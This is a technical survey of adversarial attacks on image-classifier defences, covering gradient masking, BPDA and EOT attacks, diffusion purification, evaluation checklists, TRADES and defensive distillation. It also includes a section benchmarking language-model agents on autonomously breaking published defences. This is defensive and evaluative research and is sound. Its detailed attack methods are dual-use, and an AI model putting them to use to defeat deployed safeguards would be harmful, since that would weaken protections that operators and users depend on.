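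Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off neurons in each layer of the network. Its designers had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031.

#### Random resizing and padding

Another ICLR defence resizes each ImageNet picture to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then pads it to 331 pixels with black borders of random size. This allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. The designers' strongest attack optimised each image against a small, fixed set of these combinations, and the defended Inception v3 model still classified 32.8% of the images correctly. They described an attack over many more combinations as "computationally impossible".

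Athalye and colleagues estimated the average over all combinations by drawing new ones at each step of the attack, which reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% at ε = 0.031. They counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the same image ten times out of ten, so a lucky draw could not explain the result. The designers' attack had overfitted to the combinations they chose, and its images fooled the model under few others.

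Breaking some defences requires both BPDA and EOT. One paper proposed five transformations, including JPEG compression and "quilting", which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. The paper treats the attacker's ignorance of the random choices as crucial to the protection. Because quilting is random and non-differentiable, Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over random draws (EOT) and replaced quilting with the identity function on the backward pass (BPDA). Their attacks reduced accuracy under the strongest of the five defences from over 60% to 0%, although they acknowledge that quilting may hold up better against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it works.

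### Searching where the defence changes nothing

Some defences clean an image by running an optimisation loop, and the gradient vanishes or explodes on its way back through all the rounds. Reparameterisation takes the loop out of the calculation. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the cleaning step g would leave alone:

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z, so f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))

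The attacker then adjusts z instead of x, and the gradient passes through f and h but never through g.

Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network that turns a list of numbers z into a realistic image. Given an input x, it searches for the z whose image G(z) is closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. Its designers attacked it by computing gradients back through the search. They fooled the strongest version less than 5% of the time, even with no limit on the size of the change. An attack with no such limit should always succeed, so the low success rate was due to a failure of the attack.

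For the reparameterised attack, h is simply G. The attacker looks for the z that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖² + c × loss(G(z))

The first term keeps the image close to the original. The loss here is small when the classifier gives a wrong label, and c sets the balance between the two terms. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this search always succeeded, and the changes were on average only 1.46 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

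But that result holds for an idealised Defense-GAN that always finds the closest image. The real one often doesn't, and may return a slightly different image even when given one that G produced. This was enough to make the attack fail, so Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time and left the model with 55% accuracy.

This is the defenders' best reply in the 2018 study, but it relies on a flaw in the defence. Adversarial examples exist among the generator's own images, so the remaining protection comes from a poor search. Improving the search would bring Defense-GAN closer to the version that attacks broke completely. Defense-GAN was also accurate only on MNIST, the easiest of the three datasets.

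### The 2018 results and the later record

The table lists all nine papers. Accuracy is for the defence alone, without any adversarial training that its designers combined with it.

| Defence | Dataset | Limit on the change | Attack | Accuracy left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (root mean square) | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
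| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 | EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | High-confidence examples | 5% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (root mean square) | BPDA | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | PGD | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | PGD | 15% |

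The study left out two papers with provable guarantees and one that claimed only black-box security. Designers of the defences it covered had generally tested them with attacks that could not work, and some had explained why a better attack was impractical. Athalye and colleagues object to counting the attacker's computing time as protection. If two models are equally easy to fool, but finding an adversarial example takes one second on the first and ten seconds on the second, the second is no more robust.

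Defences continued to be broken after 2018. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They write that breaking a single defence no longer counts as a research contribution, so researchers look for failures that affect many defences at once. Tramèr and others covered thirteen defences in a 2020 paper, and Croce and others covered nine in 2022. Tramèr and others also argued that people learn more about how to attack a defence from its code than from its published description, which is often imperfect.

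### Purification with diffusion models

BPDA depends on finding a good differentiable substitute for the defence. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compared how different cleaning steps change unattacked images. Blurring filters and JPEG compression leave them almost unchanged, so the identity function works well as the substitute. Diffusion models alter the structure of even clean images, and BPDA with the identity is much less effective against them.

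A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. To purify an image x, the defence first adds noise,

noisy image = √α × x + √(1 − α) × noise

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image survives. It then runs the denoising steps. The noise should drown the attacker's small change, and the denoising should return a natural image for the classifier. DiffPure, from 2022, works this way. A variant called GDMP also uses the original input to guide the denoising.

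An attacker wants the gradient through all of the purifier's steps, but storing every intermediate result takes too much memory. According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), most designers of such defences treated BPDA as the strongest white-box attack because it does not need the purifier's gradient. DiffPure's designers went further and estimated the full gradient with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second differential equation backwards, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the numerical solver. *ADBM* (2024) describes that test as flawed and reports that two replacements from 2023 were still insufficient.

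#### Errors in the gradient

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, report problems in all the earlier programs that computed the full gradient by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them. The problems differ from one program to another:

- Too few noise draws went into the EOT average, so the estimated gradient was itself very noisy.
- A software library rounded the time of each denoising step, and the backward pass could end up using slightly different times from the forward pass.
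- For guided purifiers such as GDMP, the programs ignored the path by which the input affects the result through the guidance.

These mistakes in testing have the same effect as masking: the attack fails and the defence looks robust.

Correcting the gradient lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62.11% to 48.05% under the usual scoring. The attack used 10 steps, whereas earlier work had used up to 100. Kassis and colleagues then questioned the scoring, because earlier tests purified the final adversarial image only once before checking the label. Each purification uses different noise, so an attacker whose image fails once can submit it again and may succeed.

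The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly at ε = 8/255, first when all ten purifications must give the right label and then when a majority vote decides the label.

| Test | DiffPure | GDMP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack, all ten correct | 89.06 | 91.80 |
| BPDA, all ten correct | 32.81 | 27.73 |
| Full gradient, earlier program, all ten correct | 36.91 | 31.05 |
| Full gradient, corrected program, all ten correct | 17.19 | 7.03 |
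| BPDA, majority vote | 72.27 | 53.52 |
| Full gradient, corrected program, majority vote | 39.45 | 16.80 |

In the earlier program, attacks using the supposedly exact gradient were less effective than attacks using BPDA's crude approximation. The corrected gradient roughly halved DiffPure's accuracy and cut GDMP's by more than three quarters. Some of that drop comes from the change of attack, since the earlier program ran PGD and the new one ran AutoAttack. Kassis and colleagues used only 256 test images, so one percentage point is two or three images, but the main differences are far larger.

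The errors also misled attack designers. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argued that EOT itself was the problem, because some purifications of an image are vulnerable and others are not, and averaging over both kinds produces a poor direction. Their attack concentrates on the vulnerable ones, and in their own tests it did much better than the ordinary full-gradient attack. Kassis and colleagues reran it with the corrected gradient. Under majority vote on DiffPure, it left 38.28% accuracy, compared with 39.45% for the ordinary attack, a difference of three images. On GDMP it did worse than the ordinary attack, leaving 25.39% compared with 16.80%. Most of the apparent need for a special attack seems to have come from the faulty gradients.

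Kassis and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why the ordinary attack is enough. The denoiser is a neural network, so an attacker can fool it too, whereas the argument for purification assumes that denoising pulls any input back towards natural images. With an accurate gradient, the attack steers the denoising so that the purifier produces an image the classifier gets wrong. Measurements in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* loosely fit this explanation. Purification seldom restored the model's original response to the clean image, and more often weakened or redirected the change the attack had caused.

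#### Voting, and a different kind of change

Majority voting helps DiffPure, which keeps 39.45% accuracy under the corrected attack when it votes among ten purifications. Kassis and colleagues attribute this to the amount of randomness, since noise drowns out sharp changes to individual pixels on most draws. They therefore tried smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels. Their low-frequency attack learns a separate blurring filter for each pixel and keeps the image within a threshold on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. Against majority voting, it left at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.39% on ImageNet.

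The attack is not restricted to changes of at most 8/255, so these figures do not refute a claim about changes within that limit. They matter if an operator has to worry about larger changes. An attacker who only needs people not to notice anything has no reason to stay within the limit.

*TARO* (2026), which proposes a new diffusion purifier, confirms that the low-frequency attack defeats standard ones, two of which kept 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It reports that its own design remains substantially more robust, including against images built to fool a version of DiffPure. Such evidence deserves caution, as *Keep It Real* notes that the researchers who broke DiffPure in 2023 proposed an improved purifier and tested it only with the attack that had broken the old one.

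### Compression with realistic reconstructions

The strongest recent case for purification comes from learned compression. One neural network compresses the image, discarding detail, and a second reconstructs it. Some of these networks are trained only to keep the reconstruction close to the original. Others are trained for realism and fill in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, where the original detail has been lost.

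*Keep It Real* tested both kinds in front of ImageNet classifiers. The researchers used ordinary PGD with the compressor's own gradient, BPDA with the identity, and BPDA with a second network trained to imitate the compressor. They also tried attacks that aimed to distort the reconstruction, and attacks that took the gradient from a less realistic setting of the same compressor.

Higher realism gave higher accuracy in every comparison. With a ResNet-50 classifier at ε = 8/255, the compressor CRDR kept 8.60% accuracy at its low-realism setting and 21.18% at its high-realism setting. MRIC, another adjustable compressor, kept 12.20% and 21.10%. JPEG, which has no realism setting, kept 0.24%. At ε = 4/255, MRIC kept 39.00% at its high-realism setting.

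The researchers conclude that realistic reconstructions give some inherent robustness and that gradient masking does not explain the result. A stronger attack might still do better, since theirs ran for only ten steps by default. Even on the published figures, the best model misclassifies about four in five images at 8/255. The comparison between high and low realism is more informative than the absolute numbers, and on that comparison attackers have not yet completely broken realistic compression.

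### Language models as attackers

Breaking a defence used to take an expert with time to read its code. AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark from Carlini and colleagues, measures how much of that work a language model can do alone. They filtered 612,495 papers down to 211 that described sufficiently different defences and came with code. They could not get most of the code to run after several hours of effort, often because it depended on outdated software, so the final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, they added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be short and easy to analyse.

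The agent, a language model that can write files and run programs, gets the defence's code, a limit on the change and 1,000 images. It has to return 1,000 altered images. Carlini and colleagues count a defence as broken if its accuracy falls below half of what it was without an attack. Their agent works in four stages:

1. Get the defended model to take an image and return scores.
2. Make that computation differentiable.
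3. Try one step along the gradient, to check that the direction is useful.
4. Extend this to a many-step attack.

The second stage is where an expert would use BPDA.

The July 2025 version of the paper by Carlini and colleagues has the newest scores. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from the March 2025 version.

| Attacker | Teaching exercises broken | Research code broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
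| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Performance on the exercises is a poor guide to performance on research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 scored almost the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real implementations. The exercises keep the ideas behind the defences but remove the clutter of research code, so much of the gap must come from the code.

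Carlini and colleagues traced where Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on the 51 real implementations. It got 31 through the first stage, 22 through the second, 13 through the third and 11 through the fourth. Of its 40 failures, 20 came before it had tried to compute any gradient, 9 came from components it could not make differentiable, and 11 came from gradients that did not lead to successful attacks. In one case, the model replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient, the sum of the image's pixel values, which was nonzero but useless. It never found the right repair for a defence that had obfuscated gradients.

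The scores may overstate or understate how well models can break these defences. Carlini and colleagues warn that a successful attack does not prove the original defence broken, because they may have run a simplified version of it or chosen poor settings. Some published attacks on these defences may also be in the models' training data, although giving a model the relevant attack paper did not noticeably help. No model in the March version broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, an old machine-learning library, but this was mostly because the models kept calling functions that it doesn't have, not because the defences were robust. An attempted attack costs only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. The newest scores date from mid-2025, so they probably understate what current models can do.

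## Tests that tell masked gradients from real robustness

The designers of some broken defences had evidence of masking in their own results. With thermometer encoding, for example, transferred adversarial examples succeeded more often than the white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of this kind, none of which should appear when a white-box attack works properly.

1. One-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
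2. Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and also has the gradient.
3. Attacks with no limit on the change succeed less than 100% of the time. Without a limit, the attacker can swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog, so any failure is the attack's fault.
4. Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses. Trying 100,000 random points is a very poor way to search thousands of dimensions, and a gradient attack should do better.
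5. A larger limit does not raise the success rate. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255.

These checks can take very little work. On the rounded model, PGD stays at x = 0.52 whether the limit is 0.04 or 0.4, even though every x above 0.55 gets a "yes". A tester who raised the limit would see that something was wrong with the attack.

### Zero gradients from floating-point arithmetic

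The classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot* show the same pattern. The researchers trained ResNet-20, a standard image classifier, to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. They trained one version on clearly filled and clearly blank bubbles, and another on those plus ambiguous marks. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 bubbles that each version still classified correctly under a white-box attack, first with the usual loss and then with a changed one.

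| Limit | Clear marks only, usual loss | Clear marks only, changed loss | With ambiguous marks, usual loss | With ambiguous marks, changed loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4/255 | 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 0 |
| 8/255 | 100 | 100 | 30.4 | 0 |
| 16/255 | 100 | 99.5 | 64.7 | 0 |
| 64/255 | 100 | 50.0 | 64.5 | 0 |
| 255/255 | 100 | 0 | 64.4 | 0 |

At a perturbation limit of 255/255, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so the true robust accuracy is 0%. With the usual loss, one version's measured accuracy stayed at 100% and the other's rose as the limit grew.

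The models described earlier were so confident that their probabilities rounded to exactly 1 and 0. The rounding happens in the softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. For one filled bubble, the raw scores were 49.2 for "marked" and −48.6 for "blank", and the computer recorded the probability of "blank" as zero. A similar bubble with raw scores of 18.5 and −18.1 gave "blank" a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which was enough to preserve a gradient. Starting the attack from a random point does not reliably help, because the gradient can be zero there too.

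The researchers changed the loss to the raw score of the wrong class minus that of the correct class. Its slope is 1 with respect to the first score and −1 with respect to the second, however confident the model is, so it avoids the saturation that also affects defensively distilled models.

The version trained only on clear marks still scored 100% at 8/255 after the change. Its gradients had been masked, but it also seems to have been robust within that limit. A zero gradient makes a gradient-based test uninformative, but it doesn't show that the model is weak.

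### Passing the checks, and failing them

Researchers soon began to treat passing the checks on the list as proof that a defence does not mask its gradients. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) runs several of the checks for this purpose, and *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) treats normal results on them as a sign of unmasked gradients. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case. Several of the checks compare one attack with another, so a defence that weakens all the attacks by a similar amount leaves them in the expected order and passes those checks.

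Random noise could have this effect because it makes the gradient unreliable for one-step and iterative attacks alike, and disturbs the scores that a black-box attacker compares between queries. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) examined parametric noise injection, which adds noise to a network's weights or internal signals and learns during training how much to add. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues took that result from the designers' paper and tested the defence with EOT, which averages the gradient over random draws of the noise.

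They compared each noisy network with the same network adversarially trained without noise. On 100 ImageNet classes at a limit of 4/255, a ResNet-50 kept 50.94% accuracy under PGD without noise and 60.60% with noise in its weights. When the attack averaged over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network kept only 44.50%, so the noise had made it less robust. The same reversal occurred in all 16 noisy models they trained, across two architectures and two limits.

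Adversarial training gave these models most of their robustness, and masking accounted only for the apparent improvement. The attacks therefore partly succeeded, so the checklist had no gross failure to detect. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but expect some masking to escape detection even then. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) objects that the checks mostly give yes-or-no answers, and proposes ways to measure how much masking a network has.

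When a stronger attack does less damage than a weaker one, masked gradients may be the cause, but this warning sign can be a false alarm. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked an object detector, a model that draws labelled boxes around the things in an image. Ten steps of PGD reduced its accuracy by 92.0%, while a stronger 100-step attack reduced it by only 89.4%. But both attacks were minimising the detector's total confidence in its boxes, and by that measure the stronger one did far better, removing 89.0% of the boxes compared with 29.0%. The anomaly arose because the attacks optimised total confidence while the researchers measured accuracy. Kang and Baek offer further, indirect evidence that the gradients were informative, but a gradient-free attack aimed at accuracy would test this more directly.

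### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, has no settings to tune. An image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all four attacks:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes and uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search with a loss computed from the raw scores.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
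- Square Attack is the random search described earlier, which uses scores but no gradients.

For raw scores z and correct class y, the second attack's loss is

DLR = (highest wrong score − z_y) / (highest score − third-highest score)

The loss is divided by a gap between scores, so multiplying every raw score by 100 leaves it unchanged, and making a model more confident does not by itself weaken this attack. Square Attack is included for models whose gradients are useless under any loss. If it finds adversarial examples that the other three attacks miss, a black-box attack has beaten white-box ones.

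According to *Auto-ART*, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than ten points. They did not design an attack for any particular defence, so poorly tuned tests caused much of the earlier overstatement of robustness.

AutoAttack still needs adapting to some models. Its DLR loss uses the third-highest class score, so it is undefined for two-class tasks, and the ballot researchers had to drop the denominator. A step with no useful derivative needs BPDA, and a random defence needs EOT. For example, *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) describes a random defence that puts four small trained filters in front of an ImageNet classifier, chosen so that the gradients through different filters point in different directions. Accuracy was 74.30% when AutoAttack used only the underlying classifier,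 and 50.12% when it took account of the filters and averaged over them.

AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples even on an ordinary network. *Auto-ART* cites an attack called Margin Decomposition that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Margin Decomposition targets cases where one term of the loss dominates the gradient and pulls the search in a poor direction.

### Masking that depends on the random seed

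TRADES, the variant of adversarial training mentioned earlier, shows why a gradient-free attack belongs in routine testing. Instead of the correct label for each attacked image, it teaches the model to give that image the same probabilities as the original:

loss = cross-entropy(f(x), y) + β × max over permitted δ of KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and β sets the weight of the second term. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained models on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with identical settings but different random seeds. The table compares two of these runs.

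| Test | Regular run | Masked run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, ten steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| Square Attack alone | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

A developer who chose between these models by PGD score would pick the one that is about half as robust. The masked model is also more accurate on unattacked images, so the developer would have no obvious reason to doubt the choice.

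Li and colleagues then trained ten models at each of several settings. They counted a run as masked if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. With β = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were masked with batches of 128 images, seven with 256 and none with 512. With β = 1, every run was masked at every setting they tried, and with β = 6 almost none were. A weak second term (low β), small batches and a high learning rate all increase the risk of masking, but runs with the same settings can still differ.

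During the masked runs, the model sometimes classified attacked training images more accurately than the originals, so the attack was making the images easier to classify. Tramèr and colleagues had found similar behaviour after training with a single-step attack. TRADES trains with a multi-step attack, so using more steps does not always prevent masking. Some runs later recovered without intervention.

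### Checks on the gradient itself

Li and colleagues detect masking during training with a quantity called FOSC, short for first-order stationary condition. Let x′ be the image on which the attack finished and g the gradient there:

FOSC = max over permitted δ of the sum over i of (xᵢ + δᵢ − x′ᵢ) gᵢ

FOSC uses the gradient to estimate how much the loss could rise if the attack moved to the best permitted image. In the three-value example from the first section, the attack ended at (0.53, 0.17, 0.83). If the gradient there is still (2.0, −0.5, 0.1), every value is already at its best limit and FOSC is 0. If the first value's slope is instead −2.0, moving that value from 0.53 to 0.47 should raise the loss by 0.12, so FOSC is 0.12 and the attack has stopped too early. When FOSC exceeds a threshold, Li and colleagues add random noise to the training images to push the model out of the masked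 state.

FOSC can mislead because it is also 0 whenever the gradient is 0. The attack would appear to have converged on both the saturated ballot classifiers and the rounded model.

Another check compares the gradient with finite differences. The tester picks a direction v, moves the image a short distance η each way, and compares two estimates of the slope:

v · gradient, and [loss(x + ηv) − loss(x − ηv)] / 2η

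A large mismatch means that the computed gradient does not describe the loss. The result depends on the step size η. At x = 0.52 in the rounded model, the score's gradient is 0, and moving by 0.01 each way also gives a slope of 0, so the model passes. Moving by 0.04 gives a slope of 5.8 and exposes the problem. With small steps, the check can find programming errors but cannot detect that a correct gradient is useless.

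Guesmi and Shafique ran this check on DRIFT with ten random directions per image. They found median mismatches of 0.005 to 0.008 and concluded that the gradients were informative. But their gradients had a median length of 1.67, and an image of the usual size for this model has 150,528 values, so the slope along a random direction is typically about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004. The mismatch is at least as large as that slope, so a gradient of zero would have scored about as well. Some mismatch was to be expected because they computed the gradient with the identity in place of the filters, but with a mismatch this large, the check cannot support their conclusion.

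They also plotted the loss around an image along two random directions and found a smooth surface. If those directions have unit length, as their description implies, the plot extends 0.012 from the image. An attack that changes every pixel value by 4/255 moves the image about 6.1, roughly 500 times as far.

### A claim that goes beyond the checks

*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) proposes a defence for malware detectors that rounds a file's features more coarsely when the detector is uncertain and uses a second set of features for doubtful files. The defence lowered the average success rate of the paper's main attacks from 72.3% to 34.4%.

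One paper tested for masking with an adaptive attack that combined BPDA with EOT, and with two black-box attacks. Square Attack succeeded 24.3% of the time and HopSkipJump 18.7%, both below the white-box rates, as expected if gradients are not masked. The paper therefore attributes the results to "genuine robustness rather than gradient masking".

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi's tests don't show how much of the defence's improvement would survive a better attack, though the defence may still be worth something. Their adaptive attack succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 35.2% for plain PGD and 37.2% for another standard attack. An attacker who knows the defence can always use plain PGD, so the adaptive attack should have done at least as well, unless it had a tighter limit on how much it could change the input. More likely, it was poorly tuned. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi nevertheless call it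 the strongest adaptive attempt and treat its modest success as evidence for the defence. They also attribute part of the protection to "gradient disruption" from the rounding, which is a description of masking.

### What a convincing evaluation contains

A convincing evaluation first states how much the attacker can change the input and what the attacker knows. It then reports results for the same model with and without the defence, using the strongest available attack against each version. For the defended model, this means an adaptive attack with a loss that does not saturate, and with BPDA or EOT where the defence's design calls for them.

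The tester also has to show that the attack has converged, meaning that more steps, restarts or random draws no longer lower the model's accuracy. Removing the limit on perturbation size should bring accuracy to zero. The same test should include gradient-free and transfer attacks, and an image should count as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. If training involves chance, as with TRADES, models trained from several seeds need testing.

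A robustness claim is stronger if the same attack can break a similar defence. Guesmi and Shafique tested this by training their filters without the terms that push the gradients apart. On one classifier, that version kept 75.66% accuracy under ordinary PGD but only 3.70% under the adaptive attack, whereas the full defence kept 53.78% under the adaptive attack. This is better evidence for DRIFT than the finite-difference check, because it shows that the attack works on a similar defence. It doesn't rule out masking in the full defence, though, since the extra training was designed to make the gradients disagree and so disrupt the averaging the attack relies on. With only four filters, an attacker could compute the average exactly and run the attack for far more than the 40 steps used in the paper. Publishing the code and weights lets other researchers try such attacks.

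## Defensive distillation: the method, the claim and the failure

Researchers used distillation to shrink models before anyone proposed it as a defence. Averaging the outputs of many models usually gives better answers than using one model, but running them all for every customer takes too much computation. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean therefore trained a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large model or group of models, the teacher.

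The student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as, or instead of, the correct labels. "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" uses the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good teacher gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one far larger than it gives "carrot". The label "BMW" alone doesn't include that information.

### Temperature

A confident teacher's smaller probabilities are so close to zero that they hardly affect the student's training. Hinton and colleagues enlarge them by dividing the raw scores z by a temperature T inside the softmax:

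pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / sum over j of exp(zⱼ / T)

Ordinary models use T = 1. Suppose a model is given a handwritten 7 that looks rather like a 1, and outputs raw scores of 10 for "7", 5 for "1" and 0 for "4".

| Temperature | "7" | "1" | "4" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| 5 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 100 | 0.350 | 0.333 | 0.317 |

Raising the temperature never changes the order of the classes. The student trains on these softened probabilities, or soft labels, at the same temperature and returns to T = 1 for use. On MNIST, a large network made 67 errors on the 10,000 test digits and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's soft labels at T = 20, it made 74. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected the student's single bias term for that class, it misclassified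 only 14 of the 1,010 test threes.

### The defensive procedure

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept this mechanism but gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, since they wanted a more robust model and not a smaller one. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train the teacher on the ordinary labels, with its softmax at a high temperature T.
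2. Run the teacher on the training images, still at T, and record its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train the student on the same images and the soft labels, also at T.
4. Deploy the student at temperature 1.

The defender doesn't have to generate any adversarial examples, and the deployed model runs as fast as before.

Papernot and colleagues gave several reasons to expect robustness. Training on ordinary labels pushes a network to be certain even about an ambiguous image. A teacher might instead label a badly written 7 as 0.6 "7" and 0.4 "1", which should stop the student from fitting the training images too tightly. They also appealed to a theorem in learning theory, under which a training method generalises if the models it produces fit their training data and barely change when one training example changes. They acknowledged they had not strictly proved that distilled models generalise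 better.

Their most specific argument concerned the gradient. For fixed raw scores, the softmax gives

slope of pᵢ = (1/T) × pᵢ × (slope of zᵢ − sum over l of p_l × slope of z_l)

where each slope is with respect to one pixel. The factor 1/T suggested that a high temperature makes the model less sensitive to its input. (This isn't true at every temperature. With two classes and a score gap of 5, going from T = 1 to T = 5 makes the slope about six times larger, because the softer probabilities respond more.) The deployed student runs at T = 1, where the factor has gone. Papernot and colleagues thought that the weights would retain the lower sensitivity learned in training, and wrote that this needed further formal analysis.

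They pointed out another difficulty themselves. The student's training loss is smallest when its probabilities equal the teacher's, so a perfectly trained student would be a copy of the teacher and no more robust. Any benefit had to come from imperfections in real training.

### The reported results

They tested the defence with an attack from their own earlier work, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). It finds the pixels whose change most favours a chosen wrong label, sets them to an extreme value and repeats, changing at most 112 values. They took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 attempts per model. The table gives the percentage that succeeded, without distillation and at each training temperature T.

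| Dataset | No distillation | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 50 | T = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 95.89 | 91 | 82.23 | 24.67 | 6.78 | 1.34 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.89 | 92.78 | 87.67 | 67 | 47.56 | 18.23 | 6.23 | 5.11 |

Accuracy on unattacked images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. On MNIST, the average share of pixels the attack had to change rose from 1.55% to about 14%. However, if the same cap of 112 pixels (14.3% of an MNIST image) applied, that average mostly reflects attacks that ran out of permitted changes.

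Papernot and colleagues did not expect attackers to adapt. They considered existing attacks close to optimal against any model, and wrote that even if an attacker knew about the defence, "it is not clear how he could exploit this to adapt its attack". They noted, however, that other kinds of attack might still work. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) tested one of these, the fast gradient sign method, on all 10,000 MNIST test digits. With changes of up to 0.3, it fooled the ordinary model 88.03% of the time and the model distilled at T = 100 less than 1.5% of the time.

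### How a score gap of 500 hides the gradient

The 1/T argument holds the raw scores fixed, but training is free to change them. An example with two classes shows the consequence.

Suppose the correct class's score leads by 5 in an ordinary model. Its probability is then 1/(1 + e^−5) = 0.9933. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, and its slope with respect to the correct score is 0.9933 − 1, or about −0.0067, which is small but still large enough for an attack to follow.

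A student trained at T = 100 divides its scores by 100 before the softmax, so it has to learn a gap of 500 to produce the same 0.9933. At deployment the scores are no longer divided, so the softmax receives the full gap and the slope is about −e^−500, or roughly −10^−217. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 10^−45, so the computer stores the slope as zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

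If the attacker divides the scores by 100 before applying the softmax, the gap is 5 again and the slope is −0.0067. The gradient for the image also returns to full size, because changing a pixel moves the student's raw scores 100 times as far as it moves the ordinary model's, and the division cancels that factor.

Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change which score is highest. A student that differed from an ordinary model only in this way would label every image as the ordinary model does, so it would have the same adversarial examples. Real students also start from new random weights and train on different labels, so only experiments can show whether those differences help.

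Measurements on a real pair of MNIST models closely match the example. The average size of the raw scores was 5.8 in the ordinary model and 482 in one distilled at T = 100, which is 83 times as large.

The original results also show signs of saturation. Using 32-bit arithmetic, Papernot and colleagues found an average gradient below 10^−40 for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at T = 100, compared with 8 images without distillation. They read this as evidence of a smoother model. They also measured the CIFAR-10 student's average confidence in the correct class, counting each mistake as zero, and got 81.06% at T = 20. That student classified 81.39% of images correctly, so its confidence on those images averaged more than 99%.

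Saturation may also explain why the attack's success rate levels off at high temperatures. If the gap is 5 times the temperature, the gradient drops below the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number at a temperature of about 21, and on MNIST the success rate stops falling at around 20. This is only a rough match, because gaps vary from image to image. Papernot and colleagues thought the rate levelled off because the soft labels were already almost uniform, so a higher temperature could not soften them further. But a teacher trained at temperature T can enlarge its scores to compensate, just as the student does.

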